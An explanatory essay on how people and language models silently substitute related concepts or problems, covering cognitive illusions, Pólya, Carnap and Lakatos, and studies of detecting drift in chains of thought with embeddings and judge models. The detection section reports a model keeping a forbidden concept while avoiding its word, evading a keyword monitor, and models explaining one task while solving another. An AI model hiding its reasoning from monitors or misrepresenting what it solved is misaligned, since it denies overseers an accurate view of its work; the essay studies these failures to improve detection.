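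Most of these test problems resemble silent concept substitution only loosely, because the long, practised method still gives the right amount of water. A closer match is a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the practised method gives 42 and only A − C works. Someone who insists on the practised method, or decides that the problem has no solution, is relying on that method despite the given numbers, much like a reasoning model that applies the Fibonacci sequence to infertile rabbits.

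### False memory and spreading activation

People can also remember a related word that they never heard. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had students listen to lists such as "bed, rest, awake", in which every word was associated with a missing one, here "sleep". In the first experiment, with lists of 12 words, students recalled the missing word 40% of the time and later recognised it with high confidence. In a second experiment, with more lists, students recalled the missing word 55% of the time. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard.

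Collins and Loftus had proposed a mechanism in 1975 that could produce this error. In their theory, memory is a network of concepts joined by links of different strengths. Thinking of one concept activates it, and some of the activation spreads to its neighbours, with more passing along stronger links. Activation arriving from several directions adds up. In simplified form:

activation of "sleep" = sum of (activation of each studied word × strength of its link to "sleep")

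Suppose a list has 15 words, each with an activation of 1 and a link of strength 0.1 to "sleep", which nobody said. "Sleep" receives a total activation of 1.5, more than any word on the list started with. The person must still mistake this activation for a memory of hearing the word, so the error also depends on a failure to check where the activation came from.

Spreading activation explains false memory well and also accounts for priming, in which people respond faster to a word after seeing a related one. It can help explain the Moses illusion too, because Moses and Noah share many associations. It fits the water jars less well, because participants carried over a procedure rather than a related concept. If people solve the bat-and-ball problem by subtraction, that error may also have little to do with associations between concepts. The four human errors therefore probably don't share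 a single cause, so no one human mechanism is likely to correspond to substitution in models.

### Testing models on human tasks

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI models questions based on the Moses illusion, the bat-and-ball problem and similar problems. Among the older models, larger ones gave more of the intuitive wrong answers that people give. ChatGPT mostly avoided these answers, even when the researchers prevented it from reasoning in writing. But much newer models still fail on altered riddles, so ChatGPT's success on the classic questions doesn't show that models had stopped making the underlying error.

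The Moses question also belongs to a wider class of questions that assume something false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tests how models respond to such questions, varying the phrase that carries the false assumption, the sentence around it and how probable the scenario is. As the title indicates, models often fail to object. The paper doesn't test the Moses illusion itself, which would require asking the same question with a closely related wrong word, such as "Moses", and with a distantly related one, such as "Nixon".

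False memory is harder to test fairly, because a person can't hear a word list again, but a model can usually refer back to every word in its prompt. A model that wrongly identifies "sleep" as a word on the list has misread text that was still available, rather than misremembered the list as a person would.

### DeepSeek-R1 and difficult sentences

Marjanović and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with the effort people need to understand sentences. They first used "garden path" sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation that they later have to undo. For example:

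*While the secretary typed the memo neared completion.*

In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", readers first take the memo to be what the secretary typed, then find that "neared completion" needs a subject. The researchers asked the model whether the secretary typed the memo, and the correct answer is "not necessarily". They paired 114 such sentences with plainer versions, such as "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed", and ran the whole set five times.

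Chains for the garden path sentences were typically 200 to 300 tokens longer than those for the plainer sentences. They were also longer on items people found harder, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between chain length and human accuracy (−1 would mean that the two orderings are exact opposites). But the correlation was −0.60 for the plainer sentences, so chain length seems to reflect an item's general difficulty and not the garden path in particular. The participants had only five seconds to answer each question, which lowered their accuracy on both versions.

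The second experiment used 48 sentences like "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did." This sentence sounds acceptable at first, but it doesn't make a real comparison, because one person can't be compared with a number of girls. The control sentence replaced "John" with "boys". The difference was much larger here, averaging more than 1,000 tokens.

The chains didn't look much like human reading. Many of the chains for the control sentences were about 1,000 tokens long, and another cluster was about 3,000. For one plain sentence about an everyday event, the model reasoned at length about whether a verb was transitive, which English speakers judge without using grammatical terms. It often continued after finding an answer and sometimes repeated phrases word for word. Repetition was more common with the difficult sentences.

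Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn against a deeper comparison with human thought. Both experiments are also limited as evidence about associative error because they focused on the length of the reasoning. They show that sentences that are hard for people also lead to longer chains, but not that the model reaches the same wrong interpretation.

### What triggers the error?

In both people and models, the error is more likely when the problem is close to something familiar. People overlook "Moses" but not "Nixon", and models did better on the easy chameleon puzzle once it was about football fans. Ease also has some effect on both. People can answer a question that comes to mind easily instead of a harder one, and some models recommend walking to the car wash because it is a short distance away.

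The evidence on familiarity is stronger for people than for models. Crooks and McNeil controlled how much practice each person received, and flexibility fell as practice rose. Researchers who test a finished model can't control what it learned in training, so they rely on indirect signs of familiarity, such as whether the model can recite a riddle. An experiment closer to the water-jar study would vary the number of worked examples in the prompt from 0 to 40, then give the model a problem with a shortcut.

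Ease also poorly explains some of the models' errors, such as applying constraints that aren't in the question. Those errors may come from familiarity instead, if models have learned that questions of this kind usually contain a catch.

### Does deliberation remove it?

More thought helps people on some tasks and makes little difference on others. Asking people to be accurate cut the rate of the Moses illusion from 32.9% to 18.3%. On a series of bat-and-ball problems, most people answered wrong on their first hunch and were still wrong after deliberating. The few who corrected themselves then got later problems right on the first hunch, so their difficulty was finding the right method the first time. *Slower is not always better*, a study of response times on this kind of problem, also suggests that lack of effort plays only a limited role in the errors.

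Long reasoning also has mixed effects in models. It lowered Qwen3's scores on altered puzzles but narrowed the gap on the environmental science traps. Model reasoning differs from human deliberation, though, because the extra text a model produces influences what it writes next, and the original prompt remains available to it. A person may think for longer in silence and may forget the exact wording.

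Warnings can make both people and models see problems that aren't there. Büttner's table includes experiments by Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), who printed key words in capitals to help people spot the wrong one. Some or all of the improvement came from people becoming more willing to object to any question, including sound ones. DeepSeek R1 applied constraints that weren't in the problem more often when it was told to imagine that an important resource was missing.

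### Is there any sign of conflict?

People often show signs of conflict when they make a substitution. Those who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem are less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control problem. In reading experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991), people who missed a wrong name still spent longer on it than on other content words. They could have partly noticed the error, though reading times alone don't establish what caused the delay.

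Models sometimes show the conflict in the chain, as when one dismisses an awkward condition as a typo. This is a more explicit sign than a drop in confidence, but a chain can also contain a substitution without any expression of doubt.

Doubt in a chain is hard to interpret as well. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence didn't match what it did next, since it often went back to claims it had apparently settled. The length of a chain is no better as a sign of conflict, because the model also wrote long chains for ordinary sentences. To match the experiment by De Neys and colleagues, researchers would have to compare a model's confidence in a substituted answer with its confidence on a control problem that offers nothing to substitute.

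### Why the analogy is limited

Similar errors are weak evidence of similar mechanisms. Two students may give the same wrong answer, one after misreading the question and the other after copying a neighbour. A model could be like the student who copied. It learned from text that contains people's mistakes, so it may reproduce a typical human error without going through the process that led people to it.

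The resemblance also depends on the model. Marjanović and colleagues cite earlier work in which the older language models BERT and RoBERTa processed sentences like the one about John in a human-like way, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not. If the similarity came from a general feature of learning by association, it should be more consistent across models.

Famous test items are also a problem because they were probably in a model's training data, along with their answers. Byrd notes that the 2002 chapter and a later paper by Frederick, which added two similar problems, each have more than 5,000 citations. A model that answers "5 cents" may therefore have memorised the answer. Changing the objects and prices helps, but the model may still recognise the pattern.

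A better check is to remove the catch by saying that the bat costs $1.00, not $1.00 more than the ball. The ball then costs 10 cents. A model that still answers 5 cents has avoided the usual human error only by making the opposite one, treating the easier problem as if it were the original.

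## What separates a correct reformulation from a substitution?

A restatement of a problem is correct if solving it also solves the original. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether this is true. If a car travels 120 km in 3 hours, "divide 120 by 3" is a correct restatement of "find the car's average speed", even though they have no words in common. "Find the average of the car's speeds" looks almost the same as the original but can give a different answer.

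This standard is harder to apply when someone deliberately changes a concept to improve it, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Philosophers disagree about when such a change helps with the original problem and when it just changes the subject.

### Equivalent, stronger, weaker or merely related

In this example, the original problem P is the claim that a whole number n is divisible by 4, and Q is a restatement of P. The table lists four possible versions of Q and what each would establish about P.

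| Relation of Q to P | Example of Q | If Q is true | If Q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The last two digits of n form a number divisible by 4 | P is true | P is false |
| Stronger | n is divisible by 8 | P is true | P could be true or false |
| Weaker | n is even | P could be true or false | P is false |
| Merely related | The digits of n add up to a multiple of 4 | P could be true or false | P could be true or false |

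The last version is easy to believe because it resembles the true rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The same test fails for 4 because the digits of 13 add up to 4, but 13 isn't divisible by 4, and 12 is divisible by 4 even though its digits add up to 3.

Proving Q proves P only if Q implies P. It isn't enough for P to imply Q. Every number divisible by 4 is even, but proving that 6 is even doesn't prove that it is divisible by 4. A model makes this mistake when it checks a formula for the first ten whole numbers and declares the formula proved for all of them. The formula implies those ten cases, but it could still fail for a larger number.

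Disproving P by showing that Q is false requires the opposite implication, that P implies Q. The formula implies each of the ten cases, so a single failure refutes it, but ten successes would not prove it.

### Pólya's auxiliary problems

In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician Pólya (1957) advised people who were stuck on a problem to look for an easier one. He used the term "auxiliary problem" for a problem that someone takes up only to help solve another. He compared a solver who never changes the problem to an insect that keeps flying at a closed window when the next one is open. Changing the problem is therefore a normal part of good reasoning, provided that the solver finds a way back to the original problem.

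One of his examples is the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. Writing y for x² turns it into an easier equation:

y² − 13y + 36 = 0

This gives y = 4 or y = 9, so x is 2, −2, 3 or −3. The two problems are equivalent because a solution to either one leads to a solution to the other. Someone who stopped at "4 or 9" would have solved the auxiliary problem but not the original.

When the task is to find something, a restatement can go wrong by being too narrow or too wide. Pólya warned that a narrower condition loses solutions and a wider one lets in false ones. A solver who does both in turn can lose track of the original problem completely. Take this equation:

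x × √(x + 2) = x²

Dividing both sides by x gives √(x + 2) = x, which loses the solution x = 0. Squaring both sides then gives x + 2 = x², whose solutions are 2 and −1. But −1 doesn't satisfy the original equation, where the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. The correct solutions are 0 and 2. The faulty working also ends with two solutions, so counting them wouldn't reveal the errors.

DeepSeek-R1 lost solutions in the same way when it seated Pierre between his two friends.

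An auxiliary problem doesn't have to be equivalent to be useful. To find the diagonal of a box, Pólya suggested first finding the diagonal of a rectangle. If the base of the box measures 3 by 4, its diagonal is 5. If the box is 12 high, that diagonal and the height are two sides of a right-angled triangle, whose third side is the diagonal of the box:

√(5² + 12²) = 13

The rectangle problem is less ambitious, in Pólya's sense, because solving it doesn't by itself solve the original. The second step completes the solution. A chain of thought that skipped this step and answered 5 would have substituted the rectangle problem for the original.

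Solvers can also replace a problem with a more ambitious one, which is sometimes easier. Pólya called this the inventor's paradox. Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. Knowing only that the sum so far is *some* square doesn't help much, because adding the next odd number to an arbitrary square doesn't usually give another square. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly n² is easier to prove, because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Replacing the original claim with the stronger one is correct because the stronger claim implies the original.

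### When each average is correct

Whether a restatement is correct can depend on a condition elsewhere in the problem. If a car travels the same distance d at speed u and then at speed v, its average speed is:

2d / (d/u + d/v) = 2uv / (u + v)

The right-hand side is called the harmonic mean of u and v. For 30 and 60, it is 2 × 30 × 60 / 90 = 40. The distance has cancelled out, so "find the harmonic mean of the two speeds" is a correct reformulation whenever the two distances are equal.

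If the car instead spends the same *time* t at each speed, its average speed is:

(ut + vt) / 2t = (u + v) / 2

This is the arithmetic mean, 45. So "find the arithmetic mean of the two speeds" is correct when the times are equal but wrong when the distances are equal, unless the speeds are the same. If neither the times nor the distances are equal, both restatements are usually wrong.

Nobody can therefore judge the phrase "take the mean of the speeds" without looking at the rest of the problem.

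### Announced and unannounced changes

A change can preserve or alter the problem, whether or not it is stated in the chain. The table shows the four combinations for the trip with equal distances.

| | Preserves the problem | Does not preserve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | "The distances are equal, so I'll use the harmonic mean." This is an open reformulation. | "I'll assume the car spent equal times at each speed." This is an open change of problem. |
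| **Unannounced** | The chain calculates 2 × 30 × 60 / 90 without comment. This is a silent reformulation. | The chain calculates (30 + 60) / 2 without comment. This is a silent substitution. |

A correct reformulation still gives the right answer when the model doesn't state it, but a reader who doesn't recognise the formula has to work out why it applies. If the model changes the problem and says so, its answer to the original question is wrong, but the reader can see the assumption and reject it.

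The model may also announce a change but describe it wrongly, for example by writing "Equivalently, we can average the two speeds" when the two calculations are not equivalent. The reader at least knows which step to check. The infertile rabbits example is one of these cases, because the model mentioned the literal reading before wrongly dismissing it.

### One word can break a deduction

"Vehicle" is a broader term than "car", though it can pass for a synonym in conversation. Using it in the premise of the example from *LGMT* weakened that premise. A weaker premise supports fewer conclusions, so "I own a car" no longer followed.

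Making the same change only in the conclusion would have been harmless, since anyone who owns a car owns a vehicle. Changing both sentences also gives a valid argument, from "My vehicle has four wheels" to "I own a vehicle". But that argument no longer answers whether I own a car, so a valid argument can still fail to address the original question.

Words such as "every" and "no" can reverse whether it is safe to substitute a broader word or a narrower one. "Every vehicle needs a permit" implies "Every car needs a permit", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first. A rule that broader words are always safer, or always riskier, would therefore fail.

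### Three tests for a restatement

The most thorough test is to derive each version from the other. Suppose the car spends time t₁ at speed u and time t₂ at speed v. Starting from total distance over total time, its average speed is:

(u × t₁ + v × t₂) / (t₁ + t₂)

The solver can get from here to (u + v) / 2 only by assuming that either the times or the speeds are equal. Neither is true in the original problem, so the derivation fails, and the point where it fails shows which condition is missing. A proof needs only the implication from Q to P, but trying both directions shows whether Q is equivalent to P or stronger.

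A quicker test is to check the answer against the original wording. At 45 km/h, the car would cover 135 km in its 3 hours, but the trip was only 120 km. Pólya's basic questions also help: what is the unknown, what are the data, and what is the condition? He also recommended asking whether the solution used all the data. A solver who averages 30 and 60 never uses the distances, which is a reason to recheck the solution.

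This second test catches false answers but not missing ones. In the equation with the square root, substituting −1 exposes the error, but substituting 2 doesn't show that 0 is also a solution. The test also fails if the model checks its answer against its own restatement instead of the prompt. Pólya advised against checking an argument by just repeating it, because people tend to make the same mistake again. He suggested changing the order of the steps or starting with the weakest one.

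The third test is to change one condition and see whether the answer changes as it should. Pólya tested a formula for the volume of a truncated pyramid by varying its measurements. If the top is as large as the base, the formula should give the volume of a prism, and if the top shrinks to nothing, it should give the volume of a complete pyramid. The minimal pairs in the car-wash experiments apply the same idea to language models.

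Suppose the car's second leg is 120 km instead of 60. The car now spends 2 hours at each speed and covers 180 km in 4 hours, so its average speed rises from 40 to 45 km/h. A model that always averages the speeds would answer 45 for both trips and be right only about the new one, so the test needs both versions. The test would also catch a model that always uses the harmonic mean, which gives 40 for both trips and was right about the original only because the distances were equal.

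### Changing the words but not the logic

The third test can also be reversed. The tester changes the wording but keeps the logic, so the answer should stay the same. *LGMT* did this with reasoning problems that came with a translation into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". It rewrote the formulas using rules that preserve their meaning, had a language model translate the results back into English, and compared the two answers in each of 3,091 pairs of problems. Each answer was "true", "false" or "unknown".

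The six models answered 20.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of the pairs inconsistently, and the rate depended on the type of change.

| What changed | Example | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| The names | Replacing "social media application" with "P" | 33.1% |
| The logical form of a statement | "Every A is B" becomes "Everything is either not A or is B" | 24.8% |
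| The set of premises | Putting them in a different order | 16.3% |

An inconsistency shows that the answer depended on the wording, but not that the model replaced a concept. Renaming is especially hard to interpret because a model may use background knowledge about a real term, such as a fact about social media that isn't among the premises, and lose it when the term becomes "P". The two reasoning models also ran with some randomness that the researchers couldn't turn off, which could explain part of their inconsistency.

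Faulty translations seem to explain few of the results. In a sample of 360 inconsistencies, five were false alarms, four of them because the translation changed the meaning. This count may be too low, because people checked only the 54 cases that another model had flagged as suspicious.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-5.2 answered both versions incorrectly, without contradicting itself, in 16.4% of pairs. A model that makes the same substitution in both versions would pass this test.

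### When the concept itself is being improved

All these tests treat the original concept as the standard, but sometimes that concept is too vague for the job. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended a method he called explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, more exact, more fruitful (useful for stating scientific laws, for example) and, where possible, simple.

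A replacement concept can be similar to the original without covering exactly the same things. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) discusses Carnap's example of fish. The everyday concept suits a fishmonger, but biologists replaced it with one that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales, though people had once counted them as fish. The change isn't a correct reformulation by the standard for restating a problem, because "Is a whale a fish?" now has a different answer. But the biologists were trying to find a concept that would support useful generalisations about animals, not to preserve that answer.

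Explication can also reveal a substitution that has already happened. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis in two senses. It can make the hypothesis probable, or it can merely make it more probable than before. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

absolute confirmation: P(H given E) is above some threshold

incremental confirmation: P(H given E) is greater than P(H)

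A test result that raises the chance of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5% confirms the diagnosis in the incremental sense, but not in the absolute sense if the threshold is 50%. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap explained that some of these assumptions concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation. The argument changes the meaning of "confirms" partway through, as the faulty argument about the car does with "average speed". Carnap later acknowledged that parts of the first edition of his book had mixed up the two senses.

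### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) develops the objection with an example about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken. It appears to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, which is hard to accept.

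If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "high temperature" and "low temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show who is mistaken. But this avoids the puzzle without solving it, since nobody has explained what was wrong with the original argument or why it seemed convincing.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses them of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife.

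Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate. The bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, but Strawson's philosopher does have a question about the ordinary concept. Maher offers a better defence. To find out whether an ordinary sentence S is true, replace its vague terms with exact ones and settle the resulting sentence S′. That doesn't settle S, but it can help in three ways:

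- Writing S′ may show that S was ambiguous or incomplete.
- If the exact terms have matched the ordinary ones well in other cases, the truth of S′ is evidence for S.
- The proof of S′ may translate back into an argument in ordinary terms, which people can judge directly.

Maher applies this to the claim that seeing something that is both F and G confirms the law "All F are G". Trying to make the claim exact shows that it leaves out what the observer already knows, which can change whether the observation confirms the law. Suppose a reserve has 1,000 birds, including either 10 swans, all white, or 100 swans, of which 99 are white. A bird picked at random turns out to be a white swan. The chance of picking a white swan was 1% if there were 10 swans and 9.9% if there were 100, so the observation makes it less likely that all the swans are white. Maher then argues that the claim is false even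 for an observer with no background evidence, first for his exact version of "confirms" and then, by analogy, for the ordinary concept.

Pinder points out that this defence requires both concepts to remain in use, because the argument has to return from S′ to S. He concludes that Strawson's objection holds when a new concept fully replaces the old one and no longer gives rise to the original puzzle, unless the aim was never to solve that puzzle. For example, after the discovery of Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded both. They wanted a principled way to classify objects in space, not an explanation of what people had always meant by the word.

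A similar standard is reasonable for a chain of thought. If a user asks whether a drug is effective, the model may define "effective" as lowering blood pressure by 10 points, but it then has to explain why a drop of that size answers the user's question. Without that explanation, it has shown only that the drug meets the model's own definition.

### Lakatos and changing definitions

Mathematicians also change concepts in the middle of an argument. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations*, explores this through an imaginary classroom where a teacher and pupils discuss polyhedra, solid shapes with flat faces. Their starting point is a formula associated with Leonhard Euler, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

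V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that the result is 2 for all polyhedra. A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This shape has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Another pupil, Delta, refuses to accept the counterexample and calls the hollow cube a monster. He redefines a polyhedron as a surface instead of a solid, so that the hollow cube counts as two polyhedra, one inside the other. Alpha asks whether Delta dares to claim that he had always meant a surface. She then finds a counterexample that fits the new definition. Two triangular pyramids joined along an edge form a single surface, and the formula gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.

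Lakatos calls Delta's strategy monster-barring. Each time Delta excludes another shape, the sentence "the formula holds for all polyhedra" keeps its wording but covers fewer shapes, so it becomes a weaker claim. A model would make the same kind of change if a user asked for a proof about all polyhedra and the model proved the result only for those without dents or holes. The proof could be correct and useful, but it wouldn't be the one the user requested.

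The teacher handles a similar problem more openly. One step of his proof removes triangles from a flat network, and the pupils find a triangle for which the step fails. He restricts the step to boundary triangles, and they find another failure. He could claim that he had meant a narrower kind of boundary triangle all along, but he says that "intellectual honesty prevents me from making surreptitious changes" and admits that he needs a new version of the step. Both he and Delta alter a definition in response to a counterexample, but the teacher keeps a record of the change.

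People can also stretch a concept to cover more than it originally did. A later passage, quoted in the forum thread *LAKATOS discussion*, concerns a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame, for which the formula fails. A pupil called Pi argues that this shape didn't contradict the theorem under the original, unspoken meaning of "polyhedron", and became a counterexample only when people extended the word to include it. If Pi is right, some of those who rejected counterexamples were defending the original meaning against critics who had changed it.

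Pi's argument makes it harder to say who made the substitution, but some changes are still better than others. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post, notes that the shapes that obey the formula turned out to form an important group, those that could be deformed into a sphere. It argues that when mathematicians change which concepts they treat as central, the change is welcome if there is a good reason for it. The post disagrees with Lakatos's view that the back-and-forth between proofs and refutations drives such changes.

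A proof about a new concept doesn't prove the old claim, even if there was a good reason to change concepts. Someone who improves a definition has to say which earlier results still hold and which need a new proof.

### Why no test works for every problem

No general procedure can decide whether two statements in first-order logic are equivalent. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given statement is true under all interpretations, by checking whether it is equivalent to a trivial truth such as "everything is identical to itself". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every such statement.

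The main difficulty is confirming that two statements are *not* equivalent. If they are equivalent, a computer that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one. Otherwise, the search may continue forever without showing whether a proof is still to come.

This limit applies to general methods, and many individual cases are easy. One counterexample shows that two versions differ, as −1 did for the equation with the square root. Simpler logics also have complete procedures. For example, when statements combine basic claims using only "and", "or" and "not", a table of every combination of true and false shows whether two statements are equivalent, although 20 basic claims require more than a million rows. *LGMT* avoids the general problem by starting with one statement and applying rules known to preserve its meaning, so it never compares two arbitrary statements.

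All of this assumes that someone has already translated the problem into logic. Checking that the translation matches what a person meant is a separate task, because a proof that two formulas are equivalent cannot show that either one has the intended meaning.

Mathematical terms can also be vague. Tanswell (2018) argues that they have "open texture", meaning that their existing use may not settle how they apply to unforeseen cases. For example, people used the word "polyhedron" successfully for a long time before anyone asked whether a cube with a hollow inside counted as one.

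A vague question may have no single correct restatement. Carnap's method allows several exact replacements for the same concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of them can be *the* correct one. If someone asks whether a city is safe, a model could reasonably look at violent crime, road deaths or earthquake risk, and the best choice depends on whether the person is planning an evening walk, a cycling holiday or a new hospital. A restatement about housing costs would still be wrong. If several reasonable readings remain and lead to different answers, the model should ask which one the person means or state which one it has chosen.

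## Can drift be detected in the written reasoning?

Software can detect some drift in the written reasoning, but every method tested so far misses many errors or raises many false alarms. Researchers have tried three approaches: measuring how far the text moves from a reference text, having a second model judge each step, and having a model guess the question from the reasoning and comparing the guess with the original question. Most of the tests count reasoning errors of every kind, so they show only roughly how well a method would detect concept substitution.

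### Distance from the question

The simplest method looks for steps whose meaning is far from that of the question:

1. Split the chain into sentences or paragraphs.
2. Use an embedding model to turn the question and each piece into a vector.
3. Calculate how far each piece is from the question, and flag those beyond some threshold.

The usual distance is one minus the cosine similarity introduced earlier:

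distance(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and a step's vector is (4, 3), then a · b = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each vector has length 5. The similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

One problem is that correct solutions also move away from the question. The line "120 / 3 = 40" looks nothing like a question about a car, but it is what the solver needs to write. The contamination ratio partly avoids this problem, but someone has to write two worked solutions first.

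*Small Edits, Big Consequences* illustrates how poorly distance tracks a change of method. The researchers took 50 exercises from the programming site LeetCode and replaced ordinary words with technical ones, up to ten times per exercise. One exercise is to count the unbroken runs of "non-space characters" in a text. The researchers changed "characters" to "glyphs" and later to "phonemes" (speech sounds). They consider a distance above about 0.30 from the original explanation noticeable to a human reader.

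More than half of the explanations that moved at least this far still came with code that passed the original tests. In the exercise about characters, all six models kept splitting the text at the spaces. If the new word was only an obscure synonym, the models were right to keep the old method, and the distance was a false alarm. But if the word changed the task, as "phonemes" does, they had solved the old task while appearing to explain the new one. The distance is large in both cases, so it can't distinguish harmless rewording from substitution.

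Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one left the task unchanged but still had a large effect, shifting the explanations by a median of about 0.24. Some of this shift may be chance, because the models ran with some randomness and would have worded a second explanation differently even with the original name.

A small embedding distance can also hide a real change in meaning. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi et al., 2026) gives an example in which a grandson and grandfather try to book a cab by phone. The question asks who *was* not comfortable using the phone, and the text doesn't include the answer. The model instead reasoned about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites a guess based on age. An embedding comparison missed the change because the two questions have almost the same wording.

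### When the word disappears but the concept stays

A keyword search can miss a concept because a model can reason about it without using the word. In a small pilot experiment, a researcher gave two open models 150 questions and told them not to use a central word in their reasoning. One model never succeeded. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, avoided the word and its synonyms in 14 chains. A keyword search would find nothing in those chains, but each had at least one sentence whose embedding was fairly close to the forbidden concept.

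The size of this effect is uncertain. The experiment compared the *closest* sentence in each of the 14 chains (a distance of about 0.78) with the *average* for sentences that didn't mention the concept (about 0.90). The closest sentence in any chain will be closer than average, so this comparison would produce some gap regardless. Correct reasoning about a subject also tends to be close to that subject's central concept. Unrelated forbidden words produced no similar drop in distance, which suggests the embeddings were responding to the topic. But the embeddings can't show what role the concept played in the argument. Even so, a missing word is weak evidence that a model has dropped the concept.

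### A second model as judge

A judge model can evaluate a sentence's role in the argument, which an embedding can't. Researchers typically split the chain into steps, show the judge each step with the ones before it, and ask whether the step is sound. They can also show the judge the whole chain and ask where the first error is.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested both versions on 450 mathematical solutions in which human graders had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. One kind of edit, for example, changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but concerns the wrong number. The researchers also ran the judges on the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

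| Judge | Altered steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Altered chains flagged | Sound chains flagged | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges did much better when they were told which step to check. Given whole chains, they usually flagged the altered ones, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the sound ones. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 chains, of which 100 contain an error. At its measured rates, o4-mini would flag about 94 of the faulty chains and 364 of the 900 sound ones, so only about one flagged chain in five would contain an error. The true false-alarm rates may be slightly lower, since the human graders could have missed some mistakes.

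Plausible rewording was the hardest kind of edit to catch. o4-mini caught 93% of the steps in which only a number was changed, but 81% of moderate rewrites, a rough figure because there were only 37 of them. The steps it wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols, and its explanations for accepting them tended to use phrases such as "directly follows". This suggests that concept substitution may be harder to detect than a changed number, since it often consists of a small change in words.

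The test also leaves out an important kind of substitution, the kind that happens when the model first reads the question. Mittal and Arike define a sound step as one that follows from the steps before it, and they altered only steps between 30% and 90% of the way through. A chain that misreads the question in its first line and then reasons correctly from that misreading would count as sound under that definition.

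### Benchmarks that separate types of error

DeltaBench, introduced by He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, is one of the few benchmarks that treat misreadings as a separate type of error. It contains 1,236 long chains, averaging 4,418 tokens, in which people marked the faulty sections. "Understanding errors" made up 15.7% of errors in mathematics and 20.4% in physics, chemistry and biology, where they were the most common type. Some of these are probably substitutions, but a model can also misunderstand a problem without replacing it with a related one.

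The judges had to find every faulty section. He et al. scored the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty sections that the judge flags). The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8%. This figure covers all types of error, so the score for misreadings alone could be higher or lower. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. A model that misreads a question may well misread it again when checking its work.

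Newer judges do better overall, but not on the types of error closest to substitution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, had GPT-5.4 insert errors into long chains, then checked the results by hand and kept 130. The best of five judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored as follows:

| Type of error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Overthinking | 88.3% | 85.8% |
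| Formal errors, such as faulty syntax or arithmetic | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Knowledge errors, including wrong definitions | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Logical errors | 48.2% | 80.4% |

This benchmark has no category for misread questions, so a silent change of meaning would probably count as a knowledge error or a logical error, the two types the judge missed most often. The other four judges found even fewer logical errors, with recall as low as 25.9%.

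Errors are harder to locate in longer chains. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge records of AI agents using tools. On the longest quarter of these records, the models' accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging individual steps. Gemini held up fairly well when it could reason before judging. These records mix text with actions, so the effect may differ for pure reasoning.

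### What a flagged step means

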